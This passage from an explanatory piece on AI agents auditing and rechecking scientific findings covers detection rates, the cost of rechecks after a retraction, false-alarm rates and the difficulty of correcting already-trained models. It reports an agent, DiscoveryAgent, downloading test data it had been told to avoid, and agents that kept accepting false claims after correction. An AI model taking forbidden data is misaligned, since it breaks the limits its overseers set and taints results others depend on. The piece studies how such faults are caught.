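The other two systems' records were harder to use. One falsified report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true number was in a separate file that the summary referred to.

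Audit agents helped people as well. In the test with 36 planted errors, four reviewers with an audit agent each found 3.5 of the errors on average in an hour, while four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The difference is large, but the groups were very small, and the average reviewer with an agent still missed about nine errors in ten. Of the 33 problems reported by reviewers with an audit agent, 14 matched planted errors. Some of the other 19 may have been real errors that nobody had planted, rather than false alarms.

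While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data that it had been told to avoid. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round of the project. The researchers restored the version saved at the end of round 5, blocked such downloads and repeated the work from round 6. They could discard everything the error might have affected because it was all in one project with a complete history. If another laboratory had already used the model, restoring that version would not have corrected the laboratory's work.

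### Rechecking everything within hours

With good dependency records, agents might recheck all the affected work soon after someone withdraws a result. Suppose five findings rely directly on the withdrawn one, five more rely on each of those, and so on for four levels, for a total of 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 findings. If each recheck takes two hours and agents recheck all the findings at a given level in parallel, they finish in eight hours. At $20 a recheck, the total is $15,600. If half of the rechecks at each level leave the finding unchanged, agents can skip the work built on those findings, and the expected number of rechecks falls to about 127 and the cost to about $2,500.

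Those figures are invented and describe computational work that is quick to run. Rechecking a finding that took a month of computing or a laboratory experiment would delay everything that depends on it. Many findings may also be impossible to recheck, as with the 92 projects that Shen and colleagues had to leave out.

False alarms are a bigger problem when agents check an entire archive than when they check only work that depends on a withdrawn result. ReAgent found 82% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged about 24% of sound ones. At those rates, checking 1,000 findings of which 5% are wrong would produce about 41 correct flags and 224 false alarms. If the 1,000 findings all depended on a withdrawn result and half were wrong, there would be about 411 correct flags and 118 false alarms. A flag would then be right 78% of the time instead of 16%, because errors are more common among the findings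 being checked.

Automatic withdrawal would still be risky. In the example with 780 dependent findings, a single false alarm about the finding they all depend on could make agents withdraw all of them, including many sound ones. Marking the findings as under review would warn users while somebody reruns the decisive test, but work that relies on those findings may have to wait.

Correction within hours is least realistic for models already trained on the error. A developer can leave the withdrawn paper out of the next training run, but that doesn't change the models already in use. A dependency record can show that a model's training data included the paper, but not which answers the paper influenced. The researchers who found the protein data leak could go back to an earlier version and repeat a few rounds. Doing the same for a large language model could mean repeating much of its training.

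Agents running on the affected model might also do the rechecks, and they could approve the withdrawn result for the same reason they accepted it before. Rerunning an experiment helps only if the agents follow the new evidence, which agents in the tests with reversed gene data did not always do. A developer could instead send every agent a list of withdrawn results, but in Yu and colleagues' experiment, more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the false claim even after a direct correction.
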